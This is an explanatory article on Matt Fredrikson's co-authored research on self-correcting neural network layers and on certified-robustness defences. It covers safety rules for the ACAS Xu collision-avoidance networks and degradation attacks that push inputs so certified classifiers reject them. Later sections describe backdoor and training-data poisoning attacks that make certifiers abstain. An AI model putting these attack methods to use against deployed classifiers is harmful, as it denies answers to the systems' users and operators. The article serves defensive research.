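# Matt Fredrikson's work on self-correcting neural networks and attacks on certified models

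## Two papers on guarantees enforced while a network runs

A neural network learns its task from examples instead of following steps written by an engineer. It can therefore do well on test data and still break a safety rule on an input nobody tried, and an attacker can often change its answer by altering an image too slightly for anyone to see. Researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees against both failures. Much of that work happens before anyone uses the network, either in training or in a proof about the trained network. Other methods add a check each time the network runs, and change or withhold the answer if the check fails.

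Computer scientist Matt Fredrikson co-wrote two papers of this last kind at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He later cofounded Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests language models for AI developers before release, and was its chief executive in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a final layer that reorders a network's scores whenever they break a stated rule. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022) covers networks that give no answer when the answer can't be proved stable, and shows that an attacker can make such a network reject inputs it would have classified correctly. Klas Leino, Ravi Mangal, Bryan Parno, Corina Păsăreanu and Fredrikson wrote both papers, with Aymeric Fromherz on the first and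 Chi Zhang on the second.

The self-correction paper came out on 23 July 2021 as "Self-Repairing Neural Networks". It took its present title in a revision on 10 June 2022, and Mangal presented it on 1 August at FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for systems with machine-learned parts. The degradation paper appeared the same year in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The earlier title could mislead, because "repair" in this literature often means editing a network's internal weights, which the method does not change. In *Research Statement*, Mangal still describes the method as repairing outputs at run time. He also places his work within formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats a program as a mathematical object and tries to prove that it meets its specification, and both papers share that outlook.

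### Scores, classes and small changes

A classifier is a program, here a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose there are five classes, and for some input the network computes the raw scores, called logits, 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, which is the second. It would make the same prediction if that logit were 501 instead of 900. The size of the lead, 400 points over the runner-up, is useful for working out how much disturbance it would take to change the prediction.

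An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a standard example, a little noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon, though a person still sees a panda. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), a position paper Fredrikson co-wrote, also lists physical examples, including eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a vehicle's vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit.

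Proving anything about slight changes to an input requires a way to measure them. Researchers choose a distance between inputs and a budget, epsilon (ε), the largest change they assume the attacker can make. One common distance, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value in the image. Another, ℓ2, is straight-line distance, with every colour value in the image as one coordinate. A common ℓ2 budget is 36/255, where colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. This budget lets an attacker change one value by 36 steps, or a hundred values by 3.6 steps each.

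A network F is locally robust at an input x if every input within ε of x gets the same class as x:

for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(x′) = F(x).

This definition does not require the network's answer to be correct, so a network that labels every picture a panda is locally robust everywhere, even though it is useless. Robustness is called "local" because it is a property of a network at a particular input. The same network may be robust at one photograph but not at another that lies close to the boundary where its answer changes.

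Critics have called this picture of the attacker too weak, because real attackers do not confine themselves to tiny changes, and too strong, because it assumes full control over every pixel, which few attackers have. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge both criticisms but defend robustness against such an attacker as a minimal requirement. That limited claim seems right. A classifier whose output changes in response to invisible noise has a defect whatever else an attacker might try, but removing the defect does not make the larger system secure.

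### What a certifier proves

An engineer can test a network by attacking it, but if those attacks fail, a better one may still succeed. The share of test inputs that the network gets right under the best available attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

A certifier tries to get out of this contest by proving local robustness at a given input. It returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it does not. The certifier is *sound* if it never certifies wrongly, that is, if

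C(x) = 1 implies that F is locally robust at x.

A certifier is *complete* if it certifies every robust input. A 0 from a sound and complete certifier means that some input within ε gets a different class, while a 0 from an incomplete one may mean only that it failed to prove the input robust.

Soundness by itself is easy to achieve, since a certifier that always returns 0 is sound, but it is also easy to lose by accident. Mangal describes finding that cascades, a popular way of combining several networks, could certify an input as robust even when another input within ε of it got a different prediction. Attackers could exploit this.

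The five scores from earlier show how a fast, sound and incomplete certifier can work. The top score leads by 400. Suppose the gap between the top score and any other provably shrinks by at most 1,000 per unit of distance the input moves. An attacker then has to move the input by at least 400/1,000 = 0.4 to change the prediction, so the certifier can safely return 1 for any ε below 0.4. The 1,000 is a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function can change.

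Engineers can compute such a bound once, before deployment, usually by multiplying the bounds for the network's layers. At run time the certifier needs only the scores and a comparison. Multiplying also loses precision, because if each layer's bound is a little too high, the errors compound with depth. If the true rate in the example is 500, the prediction holds for any change smaller than 0.8, but the certifier, which uses 1,000, still returns 0 at an ε of 0.5.

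Complete certifiers avoid that waste but take longer to run. The problem they solve is NP-complete for general networks, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Mangal and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, the leading methods could need as much as five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of the cases on one small image network. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (August 2025) still described complete verifiers as struggling to scale and incomplete ones as losing too much precision on deep networks.

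Another family of certifiers gives guarantees that hold with high probability, usually 99.9% or more, rather than with certainty. These certifiers add random noise to the input many times, count how often the network gives each answer, and derive the guarantee from those counts. They are not strictly sound, because they can occasionally certify an input wrongly, and the sampling makes them slow. Researchers typically evaluate them on 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

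### Ways to make a network obey a rule

An engineer might want a network to be locally robust, or to follow rules specific to its job. For example, a driving system might need a rule that "accelerate" never gets the highest score when an obstacle is within ten metres. Training on good examples makes a network likely to follow such a rule, but the engineer wants a guarantee.

The obvious approach is to verify the network after training. A verifier takes the network and the rule, and either proves that no input breaks the rule or finds one that does. Besides the running time, the problem is that when the verifier finds such an input, the engineer still has no safe network to use.

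One can add the counterexamples to the training data, then retrain and verify again until the network passes. Every round requires a full verification, and the loop may never end, since training that removes one violation can introduce another elsewhere.

Weight repair is a more targeted approach that directly edits some of a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that the rule holds. For certain kinds of network and rule, repair methods can prove that the edited network complies. But they can reduce accuracy, because each weight affects the answers for many inputs, and an edit that fixes a violation for one input can spoil correct predictions for others. Repair methods rely on heuristics to limit that damage.

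The engineer could also build the rule into training from the start. Training minimizes a quantity called the loss, and the engineer can add a penalty to the loss for every violation. This is easy and tends to make violations rarer. But it does not guarantee that the trained network will obey the rule, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to trade for a smaller penalty.

The remaining option is to check each output at run time. The engineer then needs a guarantee only for the input that has just arrived, rather than for all possible inputs in advance. This is a much smaller problem, but the system has to solve it for every input before it can return a prediction, so the method must be fast. Mangal and colleagues rule out certifiers that depend on sampling or constraint solving because they take too much computation, and favour Lipschitz-based certifiers because these do most of their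 work beforehand.

Engineers can combine these approaches, and Fredrikson's group came to think they should do so for robustness. The 2023 position paper argues that certification is mainly useful when training has prepared the network for it. A loose but fast certifier does badly on a network trained without it in mind. If training rewards a small, tight Lipschitz bound, the same certifier can do well, and it is quick enough to run on every input after deployment. By contrast, engineers can attach the self-correcting layer to an existing network of any size or design.

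The two papers also deal with different kinds of property. A rule about the order of the scores applies to one input at a time, so running the network once shows whether the scores comply. Local robustness compares the answer at one input with the answers at all the inputs around it. A single run can't establish that, so the system needs a certifier. This difference affects what the system can do after a failure. A rule about scores describes an acceptable answer, so a program can find one. When a robustness check fails, an attacker may have pushed the input across a boundary, or the certifier may have been too loose. In either case, the 0 doesn't identify the right class.

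Networks with a robustness check therefore usually *reject* the input, or abstain, which means that they return no class. With ⊥ standing for "no class", the protected network is

F⊥(x) = F(x) if C(x) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise.

When the check passes, the user can rely on the answer even if an attacker has tampered with the input, because the original lies within ε of the received input and the certifier has proved that everything within ε gets the same class. When the check fails, a fallback has to take over. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023) points out that the fallback usually takes extra resources and can require a human operator, and that some systems give no prediction at all.

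The other response is to *correct* the output. The self-correcting layer leaves scores unchanged if they satisfy the rule and otherwise rearranges them until they do. The surrounding system therefore still receives a class and needs no fallback. Someone must first write the rule in a form that a program can test against every input.

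## Writing a safety rule and correcting the output to meet it

Researchers often test such rules on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of its own aircraft and a nearby one, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no change of course), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up its answer in a table of about two gigabytes, which is too large for the computers on many drones, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the approximate time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The approximation introduced errors. The team behind Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, wrote ten safety rules for the system and reported that 36 of the 45 networks broke at least one.

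### An aircraft rule as a formula

One of the ten rules covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* expresses rules of this kind as *safe-ordering constraints*. Each has a precondition P, which is a test on the input, and a postcondition Q, which is a requirement on the order of the scores. A network f satisfies the constraint at an input x if

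P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

For the intruder rule, P is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is its direction in radians, ψ is the angle between the two headings, and the last two quantities are the aircraft's speeds in feet per second. A θ near zero puts the intruder straight ahead, and a ψ near π means that it is flying the opposite way. If y₀ is the score for "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ are the scores for the four turns, Q is

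y₀ < y₁ or y₀ < y₂ or y₀ < y₃ or y₀ < y₄.

The rule requires at least one turn to score higher than "clear of conflict". It doesn't specify which turn, so the network still has to learn that from data.

Other postconditions can combine any number of such comparisons with "and" and "or", so they can constrain the whole ranking, not just the top output. The rest of the ranking matters in ACAS Xu because its sensors are imprecise. The system averages each advisory's score over the many states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability, and picks the advisory with the highest average, which can be one that ranks second in every state.

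Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules fit this form. The tenth sets a fixed limit on the score for "clear of conflict", which a rule about the order of scores cannot express. Fredrikson and his co-authors leave such limits out because raw scores have no calibrated meaning, and multiplying them all by ten would not change any prediction. That is a good reason for an ordinary classifier, but a weaker one for ACAS Xu, where the averaging makes the relative sizes of the scores matter.

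The precondition can be any condition that a program can check from the input. A distance reading is easy to check, but no known program can reliably determine from a camera image whether there is a child in the road. An engineer could use a second neural network for the check, but the guarantee would then hold only when that network recognized the child.

### How the layer reorders the scores

A self-correcting network, or SC-Net, is a classifier with the self-correcting layer attached. The layer tests the input against each rule's precondition and collects the postconditions of the rules that apply. If the classifier's scores satisfy these postconditions, the layer makes no correction.

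If not, the layer rewrites the combined requirement as a list of alternatives, each a set of comparisons that must all hold. For example, if one active rule requires "A or B" and another requires "C or D", the alternatives are A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. An output that meets any one of them meets both rules.

Some alternatives are impossible to satisfy. To check an alternative, the layer treats it as a graph, with an arrow from the higher class to the lower class in every comparison. Some order of the classes satisfies the alternative exactly when the arrows form no cycle. For example, no order can put class 1 above class 2, class 2 above class 3, and class 3 above class 1. The layer starts with the alternatives that put nothing above the network's original top class, and it stops at the first one without a cycle. If every alternative has a cycle, the rules contradict each other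 at this input and the layer returns ⊥ instead of a class.

Once it has an alternative, the layer hands the same scores out again in a new order. Take the five scores from earlier, with the classes numbered from 0:

[100, 900, 300, 140, 500].

Suppose the rule is that class 0 must not have the lowest score, but the network gives it the lowest score. The layer can correct this by placing class 1, 2, 3 or 4 below class 0. It skips class 1 because that class is the network's prediction and would no longer have the top score. It accepts placing class 2 below class 0 because class 1 stays on top and a graph with a single arrow can't contain a cycle.

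More than one order would now do. The paper illustrates the step with [300, 900, 140, 100, 500], where class 0 has moved up to just above class 2. The algorithm in the paper's appendix gives a different result. It is a stable topological sort, which means that it obeys every arrow and otherwise tries to keep the original order. It gives each class a sorting key, the lowest score among the class itself and all the classes that must stand above it. Class 2's key is therefore 100, the score of class 0, and every other class keeps its own score as its key. Sorting by key, and settling the tie between classes 0 and 2 as the rule requires, gives the order 1, 4, 3, 0, 2. The layer then hands out the scores from the highest down:

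[140, 900, 100, 300, 500].

Both answers satisfy the rule and leave class 1 on top with 900, but neither is the smallest possible change. "Class 3 below class 0" would only have required swapping the two lowest scores, but the layer never reached that option in its list. The layer guarantees only that the top class is preserved, and it uses heuristics to preserve the order of the lower classes.

### What the theorems guarantee

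The safety theorem states that whenever some order satisfies all the active rules, the SC-Net's scores satisfy them too. This is true because the list of alternatives covers every way of meeting the rules, a graph without a cycle always has a valid order, and the sort follows every arrow. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it also holds for a network that is badly trained or later retrained.

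Transparency means that correction keeps the network's original top class whenever the rules allow it. If some permitted order has that class first, at least one alternative has no cycle and ranks no other class above it. The layer checks these alternatives first. The sort then leaves the class on top because it has the highest score and nothing lowers its key.

Accuracy preservation follows, meaning that the SC-Net keeps any correct prediction from the original network that the rules permit. Correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one only where a rule forbids the right answer. It may also turn a wrong answer into a right one, though no theorem guarantees this.

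The theorems do not determine which class should replace a forbidden one. Under the intruder rule, the layer places some turn above "clear of conflict" and lowers the key of "clear of conflict" to that turn's score. The turn with the highest original score then ranks first. Promoting the runner-up is a sensible default, but the proof does not show that it is the correct manoeuvre.

The extra computation depends on the rules and the number of classes, and the size of the network does not enter into it. With m classes and α rules, where rule i has pᵢ alternatives, the worst-case cost is

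O(log m · p₁p₂⋯p_α + m log m).

The first term covers checking the combined alternatives for cycles, and the second covers the sort. The formula counts a whole matrix operation as one step, which suits graphics processors. The product can become very large. Ten rules that apply at once, with four alternatives each, give 4¹⁰ combinations, just over a million. A more efficient search is unlikely to remove the problem entirely, because deciding whether a general set of ordering rules can be met is NP-complete. In practice, the layer often stops early, at the first alternative that works.

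### The tests against ART

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* compares the layer with ART, a method that builds safety into training. If ART's training penalty falls to zero, the network is proven safe, which is not true of an ordinary penalty. However, training may never reduce ART's penalty to zero.

The first test used the 45 ACAS Xu networks and the nine rules that fit the form. The second used a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each of its 500 rules requires local robustness at one input chosen in advance, so the required answer is already known.

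| Test | Original | ART | SC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks | 0 safe, 100.0% accurate | 36 safe, 94.4% | 36 safe, 100.0% |
| 9 safe ACAS Xu networks | 9 safe, 100.0% | 9 safe, 94.3% | 9 safe, 100.0% |
| Collision detection | 328 of 500 rules met, 99.9% | 481 met, 96.8% | 500 met, 99.9% |

The safety results are what the theorem predicts, but the accuracy results need careful interpretation. The original ACAS Xu training data is not public, so the test used 5,000 random points per network and counted the original network's answers as correct. The originals therefore score 100%. ART's 94% means that its networks disagreed with the originals about 6% of the time, and some of those disagreements could have been improvements. This measure favors SC-Nets because each one starts from the network that supplied the answers.

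No test point forced the layer to change a prediction, either. According to the paper, one ACAS Xu rule allows only "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn, so correcting a violation would have to change the top class and would count as an error on this test. Such violations exist, but none of the sampled points hit one. In the collision test, no test point broke any rule. The unchanged accuracy shows that the layer leaves alone answers that already meet the rules, as the theorem guarantees, but it doesn't show how good the replacement answers are, which a pilot or an engineer would most want to know.

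The third test used CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five. The rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group as the predicted class. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of inputs, and the SC-Net on none, without losing accuracy. Here too, accuracy was never at risk, because the precondition uses the network's own prediction and the rule therefore can't conflict with the top class. The 98% is less alarming than it looks, because ordinary training rewards a network for getting the top class right and does little to raise the scores of the other four classes in its group.

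The CIFAR-100 experiments test speed on larger networks. The layer added 0.77 milliseconds per image to a network with about a million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds to ResNet-50, a standard design with about 24 million. The delay was 0.26 milliseconds for ACAS Xu and 0.58 for collision detection. These delays are short, but the networks were very fast on the graphics card used, so the relative increases were large. The paper puts the increase in prediction time at about twelvefold for the small image network, sixfold for ResNet-50, just under eightfold for ACAS Xu and under threefold for collision detection. The delay stays almost the same as the network grows, so it would be proportionally smaller for a larger network.

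A final experiment used random rules to test whether running time would grow as sharply as the worst-case formula allows. The delay rose with the number of classes, but adding rules or alternatives made little difference because the search kept finding a workable alternative early. This supports Fredrikson and his co-authors' expectation that the worst case is rare, but does not rule it out for a large set of rules that experts have written to interlock.

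### Where the guarantee stops

An SC-Net satisfies the rule as written. The English version of the intruder rule has no limits on distance or speed, but the formula applies only between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and only when both aircraft are fast, so it doesn't cover an intruder approaching at 900 feet per second. Later papers on other guaranteed networks make the same point. *CAffNet* (2026), which builds numerical limits into a network's design, cautions that its guarantees do not ensure that the list of constraints is complete or that the model of the system is accurate. *Spec2Weights* (2026), on certifying small networks written by language models, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule, which a certifier would approve just as it would the current one.

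The guarantee applies to the input the network receives, even if that input is wrong. Suppose an intruder is 1,790 feet away and a faulty sensor reports 1,810. The precondition is then false, so this rule allows "clear of conflict" to remain the top advisory. An engineer who knows the sensor's error could widen the precondition to allow for it, but the rule would then forbid "clear of conflict" in some situations where it is the right advisory.

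ACAS Xu's averaging of scores across possible states can also produce an advisory that the rule forbids in each state. Suppose two states are equally likely and "clear of conflict" scores 9 in both. A left turn scores 10 in the first and 0 in the second, a right turn scores 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and the other two turns score 0 in both. "Clear of conflict" is not the highest in either state, so the network satisfies the rule in both. But "clear of conflict" averages 9 and no turn averages more than 5, so the system issues "clear of conflict". To rule this out, the engineer would also have to state and enforce a rule for the averaged scores.

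Correcting the output gives an unmanned aircraft an advisory in mid-air, whereas rejecting the input would leave it with none. But a corrected advisory looks like any other, so it can hide a fault in the network. Engineers would be wise to log every correction, since a network that needs many in flight probably has something else wrong with it.

### Building the rule into training instead

Because the layer is differentiable, engineers can in principle train a network with it attached so that the network learns to need fewer corrections. Fredrikson and his co-authors tried a simple version of this and found no clear advantage over adding the layer afterwards. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, had more success with a layer that enforces limits on numerical outputs. They report that training through the layer performs better than correcting only at run time. Fredrikson's layer may have helped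 less in training because reordering outputs passes back little information about how to avoid a violation.

Another approach is to prove that the network obeys the rule before anyone uses it. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) splits a network into a complicated first part, which turns the input into a list of internal numbers, and a simple final layer, which turns that list into the output. It adds two small models that compute a lower and an upper bound for each internal number, and clips the numbers to those bounds. A verifier can then ignore the complicated part, because the whole network obeys the rule if the final layer obeys it for every list of numbers within the bounds.

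During training, the program searches within the bounds for a violation and makes a small change to the final layer to remove it. At the end, it repeats this until it finds no more violations or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. There is a guarantee only if it finds no more violations. It may not reach that point, since Boetius, Leue and Sutter proved in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that repairing a neural network by repeated counterexamples may never terminate when a rule covers an unbounded set of inputs. The question was still open for bounded sets. All the SMLE models in the published experiments reached the guarantee.

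Those models were slightly less accurate than the alternatives and took about twice as long to run as an unmodified network. On a task with mutually exclusive labels, a rival method that corrected every output was up to 2¹³ (about 8,000) times slower than the unmodified network. This slowdown is not evidence against SC-Nets, because the rival method solved a hard optimization problem for each input to find the most likely permitted output, while the self-correcting layer only has to find a permitted order. Francobaldi and Lombardi did not test SC-Nets, so there is no direct comparison between SC-Nets and the rival method.

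The choice between them depends mostly on the rule and on who controls the network. SMLE can handle numerical limits, including those like the tenth ACAS Xu rule, but it requires training the network. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) points out that this may be too expensive, or impossible if the network belongs to another company. A self-correcting layer needs only the network's input and scores.

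SC-Nets themselves have influenced later work less than the idea behind them has. Francobaldi's doctoral thesis, *SMILE* (2026), lists 25 representative methods for enforcing rules on neural networks, including ART and HardNet but not SC-Nets, although it does not claim to be a full survey. *ShardNet* (2026) does address how to choose among several permitted alternatives, a problem the self-correcting layer handles with a fixed heuristic. It trains a second network to choose one, then moves the output into the region that alternative allows. Fredrikson's group had suggested in 2021 that the self-correcting layer's search order could be learned in a similar way.

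## Rejecting uncertified inputs and how an attacker exploits it

A self-correcting layer can rearrange scores from a forbidden order into a permitted one. But a failed robustness check doesn't identify a better answer, so the usual response is to reject the input. Fredrikson's group had designed a network that rejects inputs before the group wrote about the weakness of this approach. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) made rejection an extra class that the network can choose.

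### Rejection as an extra class

Their design, the GloRo Net, computes the ordinary scores and then one more, for the class ⊥. If ⊥ gets the highest score, the network gives no answer. The calculation needs a Lipschitz bound Kᵢ on the score of each class i. If j is the top class and yᵢ is the score of class i, the reject score is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all classes i other than j.

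The formula covers the worst case, in which the top score falls and another score rises as fast as their respective bounds allow while the input moves by ε. If the top score exceeds y⊥, no other score can overtake it if the input moves by no more than ε.

With the earlier scores of [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] and a bound of 500 for every class, the reject score at an ε of 0.3 is 500 + 1,000 × 0.3 = 800. This is below the top score of 900, so the network answers. At an ε of 0.5, the reject score is 1,000, so the network rejects the input. This is equivalent to checking whether the top class's lead of 400 is large enough, but a reject score can also be used in training.

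Without that training, the check certified nothing on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, because the computed bound for a conventionally trained network exceeded ten million. No example in a GloRo Net's training data is labeled ⊥, so the loss penalizes every example that the network misclassifies or fails to certify. Training can reduce this loss by making the scores change more slowly as the input changes. The bound for the resulting network was 15.8, and the true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was not much larger than necessary.

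With an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the GloRo Net classified 77.0% of the test images correctly. Its *verified robust accuracy*, the share of images it both classified correctly and certified, was 58.4%. The best earlier method with a non-probabilistic guarantee had reached 51.3%. The method based on random noise reached 64.2%, but it took over ten hours to certify the whole test set, while the GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds.

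Even without an attack, the check would have made the network withhold a correct answer on 18.6% of the images, the difference between 77.0% and 58.4%. Later networks did better. Mangal and colleagues report that the best verified robust accuracy on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 rose by more than half within a few years. But an attacker can still cause additional rejections.

### Moving an accepted input into rejection

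A GloRo Net rejects every input within ε of the boundary between two classes. To see how an attacker can exploit this, suppose inputs are points on a line. The network F outputs A for positive numbers and B for zero and below, ε is 1, and the certifier is complete. The protected network F⊥ then outputs A above 1 and B below −1, and rejects everything in between.

An input at 1.5 passes the check. An attacker moves it by 0.7, to 0.8, which is within the budget. F still labels it A, but the new position is within 1 of −0.1, which F labels B. The check therefore fails and F⊥ rejects the input, so the user loses a correct answer. This is a degradation attack, the subject of the group's 2022 paper.

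The attack works on any accepted input up to 2. An input at 2.5 is safe because the attacker can move it no closer to the boundary than 1.5, where it still passes. In general, the attacker moves the input by up to ε, and the check then covers a further ε in every direction. An input is therefore safe only if F gives the same class to everything within 2ε of it, which on the line means that it lies more than 2ε from the boundary. None of this depends on the certifier being loose, so Leino and colleagues make their claim for both complete and incomplete certifiers.

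The rejected input is not an adversarial example, since F gives it the same class as the original. The attacker doesn't have to arrange this, because if the original passed the check, F gives the same class to every position within the attacker's reach. The certificate also still holds, since F's answer is constant within 1 of 1.5. It doesn't guarantee that neighbouring inputs would pass their own check.

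In the degradation paper, Leino and colleagues call defences of this kind inherently over-cautious. Their argument depends on which inputs are *valid*, meaning that they could actually occur. Suppose no valid input lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Then an input that arrives at 0.8 must have started between 1.5 and 1.8, and A is the safe answer. The certifier still does not certify it, because of points such as −0.1, where no valid input lies. A defender who knew where the valid inputs lie could answer A, but nobody knows this for photographs.

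The attack also changes how to read published accuracy figures. Mangal and colleagues prove that verified robust accuracy is a lower bound on a network's accuracy under any attack within ε. They assume that valid inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that a change of ε never alters the correct label. The theorem applies to F, which always answers. The input at 1.5 counts towards verified robust accuracy, and F classifies it correctly wherever the attacker moves it within ε, but the attacker can make F⊥ reject it.

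The floor is lower for F⊥. With a complete certifier or a GloRo Net, it is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies at 2ε. The 58.4% on CIFAR-10 therefore does not guarantee how many correct answers a user would receive from the rejecting network under attack. A guarantee would require measuring that share at 72/255.

### Looser certifiers and possible remedies

An incomplete certifier lets an attacker cause rejections that a complete one would not make. Suppose that in the five-score example the lead can actually shrink by at most 500 per unit of distance, half the computed bound, and that ε is 0.3. The certifier uses the computed bound, so it requires a lead of more than 300, and the original input passes with a lead of 400. By moving the input 0.3, an attacker might cut the lead to 250, and the network would reject the altered input. But the original was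 at least 0.8 from any change of class, so the altered input is still at least 0.5 away, which is more than ε, and a complete certifier would have passed it. A complete certifier with a time limit can also reject a robust input if it runs out of time before it finds a proof.

Mangal has since proposed a run-time check that combines fast approximate certifiers with an exact one, to balance speed against precision. It should remove the false alarms caused by loose bounds, but it can't remove those that come from the 2ε argument, because an exact check raises them too.

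Leino and colleagues tested degradation attacks on leading certified defences, found that the attacks were effective, and published their code. Mangal later wrote that such attacks can drastically reduce a model's usefulness. A GloRo Net looks especially easy to attack because its reject score is an ordinary output. Someone with a copy of the network can compute which small changes to an input raise that score, much as the training program computed which weight changes would lower it.

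One possible defence is to train the network so that inputs pass the robustness check at 2ε, but to run the check only at ε. An attacker who can change an input by at most ε then can't force the rejection of any input that passes at 2ε. However, the GloRo paper proves that two inputs with different classes, both locally robust at ε, must lie more than 2ε apart. Doubling the radius raises that distance to 4ε, and in some tasks the classes may be closer together than that. Verified accuracy also tends to drop as the radius grows. On the MNIST handwritten digits, GloRo Nets reached 95.7% at a radius of 0.3 but 62.8% at 1.58, though that is a fivefold increase in radius rather than a doubling.

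An engineer could instead check a smaller radius than the attacker's budget. In the GloRo paper, Leino and colleagues prove that a check at ε/2 is enough to ensure that two accepted inputs within ε of each other never get different classes. On the line, with a budget of 1, an input is open to each kind of attack if it starts within these distances of the boundary:

| Radius of the check | Attacker can force a wrong class | Attacker can force a rejection |
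|---|---|---|
| No check | within 1 | never |
| 0.5 | within 0.5 | within 1.5 |
| 1 | never | within 2 |

With the half-radius check, an attacker can push an input into the wrong class only if the network would have rejected the unmodified input. That tradeoff may be reasonable if the fallback is expensive and an occasional wrong answer is tolerable, but it would be a poor one for a system in which a single wrong answer can kill someone.

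Passing rejected inputs to a second network can produce false certificates. Mangal found them in this design, called a cascade, and the line shows how they can arise. Suppose the first network outputs A above −0.5 and B below, and the second outputs B everywhere. At 0 the first network fails its check because its boundary is only 0.5 away, so the cascade uses the second network's certified B. At 0.8 the first network's boundary is 1.3 away, so it passes and the cascade outputs A. Both networks' certificates are true, but the cascade's output changes over a distance of 0.8, so its certificate at 0 is false.

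### Rejections planted during training

Other researchers had already pointed out that an attacker might want a certified network to abstain. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, an early version of *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) used backdoors to make networks abstain. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and later sets off with a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. The trigger usually causes a wrong answer, but in these attacks it makes the certifier fail to prove robustness, whether or not the predicted class is correct.

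An attacker can plant the backdoor in two ways. One who supplies the trained network can build it in directly, which is plausible because many companies buy models from outside. One who can only contribute training data can add poisoned examples. Poisoning 1% of the data cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. Adapted versions of standard backdoor defences had little or no effect.

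The victim has no easy way to notice the attack beforehand. The test images don't contain the trigger, so the network's verified accuracy looks normal until someone uses the trigger. This is a reason to check robustness at run time rather than rely on a figure measured before release, but the run-time check also lets the attacker shut the network down.

A degradation attack requires no access to training, so even a carefully trained network from a trusted supplier is exposed. But the attack fails on inputs far enough from the decision boundary. A backdoor changes the network itself, so its trigger can make even those inputs lose their certificates.

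In both cases the harm depends on what happens after a rejection. Lorenz and colleagues contrast a spam filter with an obstacle detector in a self-driving car. Someone can check a doubtful email later, but the car has to act at once. Even where people can take over, an attacker who forces enough rejections may give them more work than they can handle. Engineers therefore can't rely on the rejection rate on ordinary test data to decide how much work the fallback must be able to handle.

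### Whether certification is worth having

Degradation attacks don't break the certificate's guarantee, but some critics think the guarantee itself is worth too little. Cullen (2024) argues that practical attacks still exist outside the certified region, and that researchers underestimate how the claim that a network is robust to adversarial examples can mislead people who don't know its limits.

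On the line, an attacker who ignores the budget and moves an input from 1.5 to −1.5 gets the answer B, and the check passes because everything within 1 of −1.5 also gets B. The certificate is valid even though the answer is wrong. When the input is a picture, a change that exceeds the budget may still be hard to notice, because people don't judge pictures by the straight-line distance between their pixel values. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the network classified the original correctly. If F mistakes a cat for a dog and the picture lies far from any boundary, the network will return "dog" with a valid certificate.

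Mangal and colleagues had addressed part of this a year earlier. They keep to pixel distances because nobody can define "looks the same to a person" in a form that a proof can use. If a second network were trained to judge similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once, and the certificate would then prove nothing. They add that the mathematics of small distances also works for some other changes. For example, researchers can certify a network against rotated images by bounding the angle of rotation.

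The argument for certification is most persuasive when the alternative is relying on the attacks tried so far. The GloRo Net for CIFAR-10 classified 69.2% of images correctly under a standard attack, and its verified robust accuracy was 58.4%. A better attack could lower the 69.2% figure, but no attack within the perturbation limit can push it below 58.4%.

In the 2023 paper, Mangal and colleagues also respond to the objection that robustness must reduce accuracy. They cite Leino's proof that if the classes are at least 2ε apart, some function classifies every valid input correctly, and a simple Lipschitz check can certify its robustness on all of them. Common image datasets seem to meet this condition. But training may not find such a function, and Mangal and colleagues concede that a network needs extra capacity to approximate it.

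They say much less about how people will read a certificate. One of their theorems states that an input is not an adversarial example if the protected network gives it an answer. This is correct for an attacker who stays within ε, but without that condition it is the kind of statement that worries Cullen. In a footnote on degradation attacks, they acknowledge that a failed check carries no guarantee and that an attacker can exploit it. They also acknowledge that few practitioners have adopted certified defences.

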